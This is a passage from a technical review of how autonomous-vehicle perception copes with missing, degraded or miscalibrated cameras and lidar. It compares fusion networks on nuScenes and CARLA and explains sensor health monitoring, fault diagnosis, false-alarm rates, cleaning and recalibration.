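Essl and colleagues had more success by also changing how the network merges features. Their version, SB-BEVFusion, averages the camera and lidar grids when both are available. If one sensor is missing, it passes on the other sensor's grid unchanged, so the later layers never process a grid of zeros. Each training example appears three times: with both sensors, with lidar alone and with cameras alone.

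SB-BEVFusion scored 67.4 mAP with both sensors, 64.5 with lidar alone and 20.0 with cameras alone. UniBEV, an earlier network designed for missing sensors, scored much higher with cameras alone (35.0) but lower with both sensors (64.2) and with lidar alone (58.2). SB-BEVFusion can switch to a single sensor only if something else in the car detects that the other has failed.

Essl and colleagues also tested networks on data that were damaged but not entirely missing. They used MultiCorrupt, a benchmark that adds artificial faults to nuScenes, and chose five faults: missing lidar beams, camera fog, motion blur, spatial misalignment and temporal misalignment. They tested each fault at three levels of severity and ranked the networks by mean resistance ability, which is the NDS with damaged data divided by the NDS with clean data, averaged over all 15 tests.

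| Network | Mean resistance ability | Average NDS with damaged data |
|---|---|---|
| SB-BEVFusion, averaging | 0.768 | 0.532 |
| UniBEV | 0.766 | 0.525 |
| SB-BEVFusion, keeping the larger value | 0.759 | 0.538 |
| BEVFusion | 0.749 | 0.527 |

Plain averaging has the highest resistance, but the second column, calculated from the paper's individual results, ranks the methods differently. Detection with damaged data matters more than resistance, because a car needs to detect as much as possible in fog, however well it would have done in clear weather. Keeping the larger of each pair of camera and lidar features gives the best detection with damaged data. UniBEV detects slightly less well than the unmodified BEVFusion with damaged data, and ranks above it on resistance only because its score with clean data is lower.

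### Separate branches for each situation

Zhang and colleagues' own design, Grace-BEV, adds a camera branch that never uses lidar. They train it in three steps:

1. They train the new branch on images alone, so that it can detect objects without lidar.
2. They freeze the branches and train only the parts that combine them, using modality dropout.
3. They train the whole network together, changing it very slowly so that it keeps what it has learned.

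A small network called a router calculates a weight, α, from the average and maximum values of the lidar features. It then combines the two sets of image features, giving weight α to the set from the lidar-guided branch and 1 − α to the other. Another layer then adjusts the strength of the image and lidar features in each part of the grid before merging them.

Adding this to BEVFusion raised the score without lidar from 0.0 to 32.8 mAP, almost exactly what the camera-only network achieved. The score without cameras rose from 56.2 to 63.6, and the score with both sensors rose from 66.9 to 68.3. When the lidar covered only the 120 degrees in front of the car, the score rose from 20.2 to 41.1. The additions increased processing time by only 0.05 milliseconds per frame.

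Training the camera branch first appears to be essential. When Zhang and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the model scored only 4.8 without lidar, although it also did poorly with both sensors (41.6).

The router's contribution is less clear. Its average α fell from 0.81 with clean data to 0.49 without lidar, but Zhang and colleagues caution that α is not a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability. Without lidar, the router scored 32.8 mAP, while fixing α at 0.5 gave 24.1. This difference is puzzling because an empty point cloud should produce the same α every time, and 0.49 is almost the same as 0.5.

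A second branch can't help much when both sensors are impaired. In the most severe simulated snow, BEVFusion scored 0.5 mAP, and Grace-BEV raised this to only 2.5. At the next most severe level, BEVFusion scored 7.0, less than CenterPoint, a lidar-only detector, which scored 11.9.

Other designs, such as the one in *SARFusion* (2026), select camera, lidar or combined features for each possible object, because the better sensor can depend on the object's distance and how much of it is hidden. Cao and colleagues' results support choosing for each object, since the camera was the only sensor to find 17 percent of traffic cones but just 3 percent of trucks.

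### Estimating reliability inside the network

MambaFusion applies inverse-variance weighting to learned features. For each cell of the grid, it combines camera features C and lidar features L as

F = (gC/σ_C² + (1 − g)L/σ_L²) / (g/σ_C² + (1 − g)/σ_L²)

The network estimates both variances. It also calculates g, a number between 0 and 1, from the features and from clues such as the density of lidar points, the distance from the car and whether the camera views agree. The formula still lets bad data dominate if the network assigns them a small variance.

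Narayanan and colleagues also removed sensors at random during training. In tests on nuScenes, MambaFusion kept the following shares of its scores when a whole type of sensor was missing:

| Missing sensor | NDS kept | mAP kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 87.9% | 85.2% |
| Lidar | 79.7% | 67.3% |

Without lidar, the network lost a third of its mAP but only a fifth of its NDS. Half of NDS measures how well the network describes the objects it finds, so that half barely reflects the objects it misses. mAP is therefore more relevant to avoiding collisions.

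The paper also gives conflicting figures for MambaFusion's average position error on the nuScenes validation data, 0.22 meters in one place and 0.62 meters in another. Only the smaller figure fits the model's overall NDS of 77.9.

The table below compares the missing-sensor results in mAP. The MambaFusion scores with a sensor missing are calculated from the percentages above.

| Network | Tested by | Both sensors | No cameras | No lidar |
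|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | Zhang and colleagues | 66.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 |
| BEVFusion with modality dropout | Zhang and colleagues | 56.1 | 44.1 | 12.1 |
| SB-BEVFusion | Essl and colleagues | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.0 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | Zhang and colleagues | 68.3 | 63.6 | 32.8 |
| UniBEV | Essl and colleagues | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 |
| MambaFusion | Narayanan and colleagues | 74.9 | 63.8 | 50.4 |

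MambaFusion's advantage without lidar may come largely from combining eight successive frames, which helps a camera judge distance, rather than from its weighting formula. Comparing papers is even harder when the data are damaged instead of missing. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) warns that corruption methods, severity and scoring software all differ between papers.

### Learning how damage changes an image

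*UP-Fuse* (Mohan, Drews and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to recognize unreliable camera features. The method makes a damaged copy of an image (darker, for example, or blank) and runs both versions through the same image network. The distance between the two sets of features shows how much the damage affects them. A second, small network learns to predict this distance from the damaged copy alone, because a car on the road has no clean copy to compare.

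UP-Fuse then multiplies the camera features by exp(−d) and adds them to the lidar features. The camera features keep their full strength when d is 0 but only 5 percent of it when d is 3, at which point the result depends almost entirely on the lidar.

UP-Fuse performs panoptic segmentation, which gives every lidar point a class, such as road or car, and separates individual objects of the same class. The usual measure is panoptic quality (PQ). Software matches each predicted segment to a real one if they overlap by more than half, then calculates

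PQ = (sum of the matches' overlaps) / (matches + ½ false segments + ½ missed segments)

With eight matches at an average overlap of 90 percent, two false segments and two missed segments, the panoptic quality (PQ) is 7.2/10, or 72 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

Mohan and colleagues compared four networks on nuScenes. All four had trained with images randomly removed.

| Network | Version built for lidar alone | Both sensors | Both-sensor version without cameras |
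|---|---|---|---|
| Panoptic-FusionNet | 72.7 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
| LCPS | 72.9 | 79.3 | 68.7 |
| IAL | 77.0 | 80.1 | 72.4 |
| UP-Fuse | 74.9 | 80.7 | 73.7 |

When the cameras failed, the three older networks scored 4.2 to 5.0 points lower than their lidar-only versions, so a car would have been better off with a lidar-only network. UP-Fuse scored only 1.2 points lower than its lidar-only version.

In *Perception Beyond the Visible*, which summarizes this and related research, Mohan reports that UP-Fuse dropped 1.2 points under sensor failure, compared with about 5 for IAL. Both drops are measured against the lidar-only versions. Measured against the scores with both sensors working, UP-Fuse lost 7.0 points and IAL lost 7.7, a much smaller gap than in Mohan's comparison.

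Mohan and colleagues also trained the networks on 630 daytime scenes and tested them on 15 scenes recorded at night. The older networks scored 2.1 to 3.1 points lower than their lidar-only versions, while UP-Fuse scored 0.1 points higher. Real night scenes are better evidence than artificially darkened images, but 15 is a small sample, and none of them contained buses, trailers, construction vehicles or traffic cones.

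UP-Fuse estimates only the cameras' reliability. It gets the position of every point from the lidar, so it would need a different fallback if the lidar failed.

### A reliability map engineers can check

UP-Fuse and MambaFusion estimate reliability inside a network, so engineers can't easily check the estimates before the car drives. Cao and colleagues instead built a map that gives the expected reliability of the camera and the lidar in each grid cell, based on distance, direction and the density of lidar points. They calculated these values from how often each detector had found objects in similar places.

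The map can reveal a particular car's weaknesses. On nuScenes, lidar's advantage over the camera was 7 percentage points in front of the car but 20 points behind it, possibly because the rear camera has a wider lens.

Adding the map to BEVFusion raised its score from 68.5 to 69.6 mAP, but further training without the map accounted for 0.3 of those 1.1 points. GAFusion, which already adapts its weights well, gained only 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. The map contains no information about light or weather, so it can't show that the sun has just blinded the front camera.

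### Faults that affect part of the view

If a drop of water or mud covers only part of a sensor's view, giving the whole sensor less weight would also discount good data from the rest of its view. Tao and colleagues therefore estimate reliability separately for each region.

During training, their software adds an artificial fault and records the damage at each point in a mask M, from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed). The network learns to estimate a variance V for each point, with the target

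V_damaged = V_clean × exp(αM)

For the camera, α is 3, so the variance for a destroyed pixel should be about 20 times as high as for a clean one.

While the car is driving, the network multiplies the features in each region by exp(−ηV), where η is a learned positive number. This suppresses the patch behind the water drop. The network also gives each sensor an overall weight, based on whether enough of that sensor's view is still reliable. This weight never falls below 15 percent, because even a badly impaired camera may show a traffic light.

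Tao and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometers. A faulty sensor stayed faulty for the whole route. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each collision or traffic violation.

| Method | Faulty camera | Faulty lidar | Both faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
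| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Weighting by region | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

TransFuser, an end-to-end driving network, adjusts its weights to the content of the scene but does not estimate sensor quality. Combining the sensors with fixed equal weights did worst. With a faulty camera and a working lidar, this method scored 14.7, while a network that used only the faulty camera scored 18.4. Adding the working lidar did not improve the score, although the difference is within the variation between runs.

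Weighting by region helps a lot, but the driving is still poor. With a faulty camera, the average penalty factor was 0.51, about the same as CARLA's penalty for hitting one pedestrian on each route.

The variance estimate rose to at least three times its normal value for 12 of the 13 kinds of fault. The exception was a shift in the camera's colors, which barely changed the estimate. Tao and colleagues did not test whether this fault affects the driving. They note that if a sensor loses its signal completely, the network can no longer identify reliable regions, and they suggest adding a separate check that the sensor is working.

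### What the benchmarks leave out

Most of these tests use artificially degraded data. Zhang and colleagues simulate fog by altering the images and by removing or dimming lidar points, affecting more points at long distances. But in the outdoor tests described earlier, targets in real fog and cars in real snow returned more lidar points. A network that does well in simulated weather may have learned patterns that don't occur in real weather.

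Researchers also tend to test systems on the same kinds of damage they used in training. Tao and colleagues used new routes and made some faults more severe in their driving tests, but the 13 kinds of fault were the same as in training. *SARFusion* criticizes many earlier methods for focusing on predefined damage and the loss of whole sensors. A real car could have a scratched lens, a slightly loose mounting and road salt on its lidar all at once.

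Detection scores also predict crashes poorly. In mAP, traffic cones count as much as pedestrians, and a parked car behind the vehicle counts as much as one directly ahead. The score covers a range of confidence thresholds, but a car has to use one. mAP also treats each frame separately. Missing a pedestrian in every tenth frame does little harm, because the tracker fills the gaps, but missing the same pedestrian for a full second can be fatal.

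The nuScenes benchmark also evaluates detections only up to 50 meters away, while a car traveling at 30 meters per second needs 90 meters to stop, even with hard braking on a dry road. Its scores therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a car that loses its lidar on a highway could still detect a stopped vehicle in time.

The CARLA driving score is closer to what matters because it includes collisions, but it also falls when a car runs a red light or fails to finish its route. The other road users in CARLA are simulated, and none of these studies tested a damaged sensor on a real car in traffic.

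### Deliberately misleading inputs

Someone may also try to mislead a sensor. Zhou and colleagues studied five networks that combine cameras and radar, three for estimating distances and two for detecting objects. They altered the recorded data from one sensor at a time. Even moderate changes to the camera images greatly reduced accuracy, while changes to the radar data had smaller effects.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the networks' heavy reliance on detailed camera features. The networks also filter radar points and often give them little weight. This limits the harm from false radar data, but also how much good radar data can help when the camera is wrong.

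The researchers conclude that combining sensors does not alone make a system robust, and they recommend checking whether the sensors agree and estimating each one's reliability separately. Reliability estimates like those in UP-Fuse may not be enough against a deliberate attack, because they are learned from damage such as darkness and missing images and might not respond to false data designed to look normal.

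## Detecting a failed or blinded sensor

Possenti and colleagues point out that fusion can mask a bad sensor without identifying it. For example, a fusion network can give a dirty camera less weight, but this alone does not alert the rest of the software that the lens needs cleaning or that the car should slow down. Cars therefore need health monitors, which check the sensors continuously and raise an alarm when one is not working properly. The simplest monitors detect dead hardware within milliseconds. Detecting a sensor that sends believable but wrong data takes longer and usually requires a second source of information.

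| Monitor | Input | Test | Output | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and self-test | Message times, voltages, internal signals | Is each within its limits? | Working or failed | Wrong data that arrive on time |
| Blockage check | Images or point clouds from one sensor | Is there too little detail, or too few points? | Clear or blocked, sometimes by region | Shifted sensors, scenes with little detail |
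| Innovation test | Measurements and tracks | Are the differences larger than expected? | A score for each measurement | Slow drift |
| Comparison with other sensors or a map | Object lists, mapped landmarks | Do they agree? | Agreement or disagreement | Errors that both sources share |
| Learned monitor | A network's internal features or its output | Is the scene unusual, or an error likely? | A risk score | Failures unlike those in its training data |

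### Heartbeats and self-tests

A heartbeat check measures the time since a sensor's last message. If a camera normally sends ten images a second and nothing has arrived for 300 milliseconds, the driving computer can treat the camera as failed. If the messages are numbered, the computer can also detect lost or reordered ones, and it can detect late ones by comparing their timestamps with a shared clock.

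Sensors also test themselves. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), a paper on attacks against lidar, lists one lidar's built-in tests. The lidar checks itself whenever it powers on and restarts if the check fails. While it runs, a watchdog checks for failures every 10 milliseconds.

The lidar's response depends on the fault. If dirt covers its window, it sends a warning but keeps supplying data. If the signal that fires the laser lasts too long, it sends a warning and stops the point cloud. If its main chip crashes or a power line breaks, it switches off completely. A lidar without power can't report its own failure, so the driving computer also needs a heartbeat check.

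A heartbeat check does not examine the data, so it can miss a camera that keeps resending its last good image, a fault that Possenti and colleagues simulate. The images can still arrive on time and look sharp, but they won't show a pedestrian who has since stepped off the curb. Comparing each image with the previous one catches this fault, because random photon noise makes two identical images from a working camera practically impossible.

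### Looking for dirt and blockage

Dirt on a lens usually removes fine detail from part of the image. A monitor can measure this as edge density, the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply. Suppose edges normally make up 8 percent of a region and mud reduces this to 1 percent. An alarm threshold of 3 percent would detect the mud, but a white truck or an unlit road could also trigger the alarm. The monitor can distinguish them by comparing images over time, because mud stays in the same part of the image while scenery moves through it as the car drives.

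*PRAM-R* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines edge density with brightness and contrast for cameras. For lidar, it uses the density of points, the share of abnormal points and the strength of the echoes. For radar, it uses measures such as the number of detected targets. The system passes these values to a language model, which selects the sensors to use.

A monitor can switch back and forth when a value is close to its threshold. *PRAM-R* reduces this switching by using two thresholds. For example, the software might drop a sensor when its reliability score falls to 0.4 and restore it only when the score reaches 0.6. In simulated tests, this reduced switching by 87 percent. The lidar described in *PhantomLiDAR* instead requires repeated results. It checks its window every 100 milliseconds, reports a blockage after three checks in a row find more than 30 percent of the window covered,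 and clears the report after five clean checks. Mud that covers 25 percent of the window never triggers a report, even if it hides the road directly ahead.

Simple image checks can produce few false alarms but detect only a narrow range of problems. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for surveillance cameras that looks only for coverings that remove texture and sudden changes in brightness. On one test dataset, it detected 67 percent of the events it was designed for and 1.6 percent of other events.

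The monitor raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of video. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a monitor that averaged one false alarm every three hours would have about a 5 percent chance of raising none in that time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours, the monitor would have to run for about 3,000 hours without a false alarm.

A neural network can also learn to mark dirt pixel by pixel. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) trained networks to classify each pixel as clear, transparent, semi-transparent or opaque. Their best network in the main comparison classified 94.0 percent of pixels correctly, compared with 87.4 percent for an older method that classifies small square tiles. The older method's developers used the full dataset of 76,448 images, of which only 5,000 are public,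 so the results are not directly comparable.

Beránek and colleagues also found problems in the public data from the car-parts maker Valeo. Near-identical images from the same scene appeared in both the training and test sets, which makes a network look better than it is, so they made a new split. They also found obvious labeling errors in 685 images and inconsistent labels in about 1,375. Only 39 percent of the dataset's pixels are clear, whereas most cars have clean lenses most of the time, so the accuracy figure doesn't show how often the network would report dirt on a clean lens.

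### The chi-square test on innovations

If a camera shifts on its mounting, its images stay sharp and keep arriving on time. The fault shows up in the innovations, the differences between what the camera measures and what the tracks predict. For a single quantity, such as sideways position, the test is

d² = ν²/(P + R)

where ν is the innovation, and P and R are the squared typical errors of the prediction and the measurement, as in the Kalman filter. For several quantities at once, the formula becomes d² = νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is a list of innovations and S is the matrix of their expected variances and correlations.

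If the sensor and the track are both sound and their errors follow a bell curve, d² for one quantity follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so it exceeds 3.84 only 5 percent of the time and 6.63 only 1 percent.

In the earlier Kalman filter example, the prediction was typically off by 10 centimeters and the measurement by 20, and the innovation was 25 centimeters. This gives d² = 625/500 = 1.25, which is unremarkable. The one-degree knock to a camera described earlier shifts the measured position of a pedestrian 40 meters away by about 70 centimeters. An innovation of that size gives d² = 4,900/500 = 9.8, so the camera fails the test at either threshold.

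However, a threshold of 6.63 would cause far too many false alarms, because a healthy sensor taking ten measurements a second would exceed it about once every ten seconds for each tracked object. Raising the threshold to 23.9 would reduce this to about once every 28 hours per object, but the monitor would no longer detect the turned camera from a single measurement.

Combining the innovations of several objects solves much of this problem. If ten pedestrians at about the same distance all appear 70 centimeters too far to the left, the average innovation is still 70 centimeters, but its expected error falls from 22 to 7 centimeters. The d² of the average is 98, far above any reasonable threshold. Combining objects also helps separate sensor faults from surprising behavior, because a turned camera affects every object it sees, while a child who suddenly runs produces large innovations for only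 one track.

The test has to catch the fault within about a second, because each update moves the tracks toward the camera's wrong positions until the innovations look normal again. Tracks that start after the knock contain the error from the beginning, so they produce no unusual innovations. If the mounting slips by a hundredth of a degree per day, the tracks follow the error and the test may never detect it.

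### Comparing sensors with each other and with a map

A second sensor can reveal an error that cannot be detected from the first sensor's tracks alone. If the camera consistently places cars to the left of where the lidar places them, at least one sensor is wrong, even if the tracks are smooth. Possenti and colleagues recommend this kind of check for calibration faults, because each sensor can appear to work correctly by itself. Tesla's degradation detection system cannot compare cameras with lidar, because it is for cars that rely on cameras alone.

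A single disagreement between the camera and the lidar is weak evidence that either has failed. In Cao and colleagues' tests, 31 percent of objects were detected by only one of the two sensors, although both were working. A monitor that raised an alarm at every mismatch would give constant false alarms, so it has to compare the rate of disagreement with the normal rate for similar objects at similar distances.

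The car can also compare its sensor readings with a map of fixed objects, such as signs and buildings. If one sensor places every sign half a meter too far left, its mounting has probably shifted. If all the sensors are off by the same amount, the more likely cause is an error in the car's estimate of its own position or an outdated map.

### Working out which sensor is wrong

Fault detection means recognizing that something is wrong, while fault identification means finding out what is wrong. A disagreement between two sensors is enough to detect a fault but not to identify it. If the lidar detects a pedestrian and the camera doesn't, the lidar may have produced a false positive, or the camera may have missed a real pedestrian.

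A radar adds two more comparisons. If it agrees with the lidar and disagrees with the camera, the simplest explanation is a camera fault. But the lidar and radar could also both be wrong in the same way, for example beneath an overhead metal sign. Suppose the camera misses an object in 1 percent of scenes, and the lidar and radar both report the same false obstacle in 0.1 percent. The camera is then ten times as likely to be at fault. If the lidar and radar share a false obstacle in 5 percent of scenes near overhead signs, and the camera's miss rate is unchanged, they are five times as likely as the camera to be wrong there, and a majority vote would usually identify the wrong sensor as faulty.

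*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) organizes such reasoning in a diagnostic graph. Some nodes represent possible failures, such as "the camera has missed an object", and others represent tests and known relationships. Lines connect each test to the failures that could affect its result. The software looks for the failures that best explain the list of passed and failed tests, which is called the syndrome.

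A simple method looks for the smallest set of failures that would explain the test results. A probabilistic method, based on a factor graph, also learns how common each failure is and how often each test raises a false alarm or misses a failure. It can therefore treat a failed test as a false alarm if the other results make a real fault unlikely.

The idea comes from research since the late 1960s on computers with several processors that test one another, according to *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), an earlier version of the work. That research also supplies a limit on what the tests can identify. If each test compares two possible failures, and can wrongly pass only when both are present, the number of simultaneous failures that the software is guaranteed to identify is at most

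(N − 1)/2

where N is the number of possible failures. With one possible failure for each of two sensors, this is less than one, so there is no guarantee. Three sensors allow one failure, and five allow two, provided there are enough comparisons between them.

Antonante and colleagues tested their methods in a simulator with Apollo, driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The simulated car detected obstacles with a lidar, a radar and a front camera. Eighteen tests compared the lists of objects from these sensors and from the fusion software. A pair of lists failed if the two contained different numbers of objects, placed the same object at least 2.5 meters apart or gave it different classes.

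If every test failed whenever something in its scope was wrong, the system was guaranteed to identify up to five simultaneous failures. If a test could also pass when everything in its scope was wrong, the guarantee covered only three. If a test could pass whenever anything in its scope was wrong, there was no guarantee. Antonante and colleagues say this last type is the easiest to build in practice.

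| Method | Accuracy in identifying failures | Accuracy in detecting any failure |
|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Smallest set of failures | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Blame the less reliable sensor | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Blame everything the failed test covers | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The factor graph was best at identification, but a fixed ranking of the sensors by reliability did almost as well, and the difference means little with only 165 test samples. The factor graph was worse than the other methods at simple detection because it sometimes classified real faults as false alarms. In one breakdown of the results, it identified only 67 percent of the failures, even though its overall accuracy was high. Accuracy can stay high when a monitor misses many faults because correct reports of no failure also count.

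In a separate scenario, the radar detected a deer crossing the road, but the camera and lidar software did not. The monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds of hard braking to stop. In ten more runs in different light and weather, the alarm came an average of 7.5 seconds before the collision, with no false alarms.

The alarm then stopped for a few meters, because the deer had left the radar's view and both remaining sensors missed it. Their object lists were both empty, so the monitor found no disagreement between them. The monitor also only diagnosed the problem and left the response to the car.

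### Monitors for neural networks

Since then, researchers have increasingly tried to predict which failures matter and to monitor networks that don't produce separate object lists. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) proposes raising an alarm only when a perception failure makes the car's planned path risky. For example, failing to detect a parked car in the vehicle's lane could trigger the alarm, but failing to detect one behind it would not.

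An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the network's training data. One version records the network's internal features during training, fits a probability distribution to them, and raises an alarm when new features are very unlikely under that distribution. Because the detector measures how unusual an input is, not how dangerous, it may flag a car covered in advertising that is easy to avoid and fail to flag a pedestrian in dark clothing who is easy to miss. Another approach trains a small network on past errors to learn which features tend to precede them.

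In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested both approaches on LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps, and trained error predictors for VAD, an end-to-end driving network. They measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1.

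| Information used by the monitor | LaneSegNet | VAD |
|---|---|---|
| Internal features | 0.780 | 0.868 |
| Outputs (and, for VAD, the car's motion and driving command) | 0.825 | 0.924 |

Adding internal features to the better monitor did not clearly improve it in either case. For VAD, a failure meant that the planned path was more than two meters off on average, so using the path to predict failure could be circular. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other failures, such as coming too close to other road users, and again found no clear benefit.

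This helps anyone who has to monitor a network without access to its internals, but it doesn't show that the monitor can detect a bad sensor. Advani and colleagues predicted errors in maps and plans, which have many other causes. A score based on the car's motion may mostly reflect that some maneuvers are harder to plan. The LaneSegNet monitor flagged a third of all frames. The average lane error was 65 centimeters in the flagged frames and 43 centimeters in the rest, which might justify extra caution but not stopping the car.

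Other monitors check whether the network's outputs make sense. Advani and colleagues describe Argus, which monitors an end-to-end planner's trajectories and intervenes when it detects a hazard. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether driving models that describe a maneuver in words before producing a trajectory then produce one that matches the description. This could catch a model that writes "slow down" and then plans to accelerate. If a blinded camera misses a pedestrian, however, the description and the trajectory can match and both be wrong.

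Processing power is unlikely to limit rule-based checks. *SENTIL* (2026) ran 60 safety checks 85 times a second on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, cheap computer, during two hours of driving on public roads. It completed all 612,000 cycles on time.

### Coverage, delay and false alarms

Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous faults that monitors detect, weighted by how often each fault occurs. Suppose that, of every 100 dangerous camera faults, 50 are dead cameras, 30 are blocked lenses and 20 are shifted mountings. A monitor that catches 99 percent of the dead cameras, 90 percent of the blocked lenses and 10 percent of the shifted mountings has a coverage of 78.5 percent. Shifted mountings account for 18 of the 21.5 faults it misses, while improving the heartbeat check, which detects dead cameras, would raise coverage by at most 0.5 percentage points.

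Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. It must be short enough for the car to respond before the fault causes harm. The false-alarm rate is best given per hour of driving. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots, instead defines it as the share of successful runs in which the monitor raises an alarm. For a car, a false alarm on 1 percent of ten-minute trips would mean about one every 17 hours of driving.

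Engineers test a sensor monitor with fault injection, which means adding a fault on purpose at a known time. They run the monitor on the altered data, count the faults it detects and measure how long each alarm takes. They also run it on unaltered data to measure the false-alarm rate. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit labels every altered frame with the type of fault and its severity. It can also make a fault grow gradually, to test whether a monitor detects slow aging as well as sudden failure.

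The toolkit's severity levels do not come from measurements of damaged sensors, so Possenti and colleagues treat its results as evidence of how sensitive a system is to faults, rather than as safety figures. A monitor trained on simulated faults still needs tests with real ones.

Fault injection can also show which faults most need a monitor. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran Baidu's Apollo software in simulation with and without each fault. They counted collisions, traffic violations, blocked road users and failures to reach the destination that occurred only with the fault. The table shows the average number of scenarios, out of 100, in which a fault caused such problems.

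| Fault | Scenarios with problems |
|---|---|
| Lidar turned | 95 |
| Lidar displaced | 91 |
| Lidar beams lost | 61 |
| Camera lens broken | 34 |
| Camera overexposed | 28 |
| Rain on camera lens | 10 |
| Camera colors shifted | 9 |
| Camera turned | 0.6 |

The software searched for the most harmful version of each fault, so these figures are not crash probabilities. The ranking also depends on the fact that Apollo relies heavily on lidar to measure distances. Still, the researchers reproduced more than 60 percent of the problems on a real vehicle, which is better support than most simulation studies have.

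A turned lidar was the most harmful fault in the table, and it can pass a heartbeat check, a dirt check and a count of lidar points. The color shift barely changed the reliability estimate in Tao and colleagues' fusion network, but in Tian and colleagues' tests, a reddish tint made Apollo mistake a green light for red and a yellowish tint made it mistake yellow for green.

As with obstacle detection, most alarms are false if real faults are rare. Suppose a sensor has one real fault per 10,000 hours, and its monitor detects every fault but raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours. In 10,000 hours, the monitor raises 11 alarms, of which one, or about 9 percent, is real. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would have three real faults and 30 false alarms every day.

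If a car stopped at the roadside for every alarm, the false alarms would create a hazard. A second test can screen out many of them. If about one in ten alarms is real, and the second test confirms 95 percent of real faults and only 10 percent of false alarms, about half of the confirmed alarms are real. This works only if the two tests are independent, but fog that triggers a false dirty-lens alarm in one image check will probably trigger one in another. The car can slow down slightly while it runs the second test.

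### Plausible but empty data

The hardest fault to detect is one that makes a sensor report an empty road. A frozen image eventually conflicts with the car's movement, and random noise looks wrong, but an empty list of obstacles is often correct. When nothing is ahead, a radar that has stopped detecting objects gives the same output as a working one.

Counting all the points in a lidar scan isn't a reliable way to detect a failed or blinded sensor. *AVD* (2026), which describes a remotely operated wheelchair, notes that most of a 360-degree scan points at open space, where the lidar should get no echo. A lidar could also lose the narrow sector directly ahead with little change in the total number of points.

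To detect a failed or blinded lidar, a monitor has to check for signals that should be present. The nearby road surface normally returns lidar points, so their absence suggests a fault, although a wet road can also cause it by reflecting the beams away. The self-tests described in *PhantomLiDAR* run inside the sensor and treat missing background noise as a fault, presumably because a working receiver always picks up some. This test would catch a dead receiver but not software that wrongly filters out real objects.

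A car can test the whole chain from sensor to software by checking whether it detects the landmarks on its map. If a working lidar detects 90 percent of mapped roadside posts, and misses are independent, it will miss three in a row only 0.1 percent of the time, so three straight misses are good evidence of a fault. But if the posts are 50 meters apart, passing three takes up to five seconds at 30 meters per second. Comparing the lidar with another sensor could reveal the fault sooner, if both cover the same area and there is something there to detect.

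Combinations of faults are even harder to detect. Possenti and colleagues describe how an unstable lidar scanner in fog can produce intermittent blind spots. They warn that these are hard to distinguish from normal changes in the scene and may not exceed the thresholds of monitors designed for single faults.

### Cleaning and recalibration

If the monitor finds a dirty sensor, the car can try to clean it and then check it again. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) proposes blowing rain off camera lenses with air and reviews the alternatives. Ultrasonic cleaners vibrate the lens to shake drops off, but they need their own power supply and electronics, and each one serves a single camera. Water-repellent sprays wear off. Industrial cleaning systems work well but are hard to scale up for cars because of their cost and complexity.

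Washing can briefly blind a sensor, so it makes sense to clean sensors that cover the same area one at a time. If the blockage remains after a few attempts, the cause may be ice, a scratch or an empty washer tank, which more washing won't fix.

Recalibration corrects a sensor's position or angle in software. For example, a camera might place objects 35 centimeters to the left of where a lidar known to be accurate places them at 40 meters, and 87 centimeters to the left at 100 meters. Because the error grows with distance, the camera has probably turned by about half a degree. If the error were 35 centimeters at both distances, the camera would have moved sideways instead.

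The software can estimate the angle precisely by averaging many measurements. If each measurement at 100 meters is typically off by 50 centimeters and the errors are independent, averaging 100 of them gives the angle to within about 0.03 degrees.

Comparing two sensors gives only the angle between them, so the software has to determine which one moved. If it corrects the working sensor to match the faulty one, the two will agree and the alarm will stop, but both will be wrong. The car's motion provides another reference, because stationary objects should appear to approach parallel to the car's path when it drives straight ahead. If a sensor has turned, they appear to drift sideways.

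Software can reasonably correct a slow drift in a sensor's alignment caused by heat, vibration or aging. A sudden half-degree change more likely comes from an impact or a loose bracket. If the bracket is loose, the next bump may move the sensor again, so the car needs a repair even if recalibration stops the alarm.

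## Redundancy and failures that strike several sensors at once

If a car stops using a faulty sensor, it needs another way to perceive whatever that sensor covered. Engineers call this redundancy. It helps less if the backup can fail for the same reason as the original sensor.

A second, identical front camera protects against a dead chip or a broken cable, but a low sun blinds both cameras. A front radar also protects against the sun, because it doesn't need light. But it can replace the camera only where their views overlap and only for tasks that both can do, which excludes distinguishing a red traffic light from a green one.

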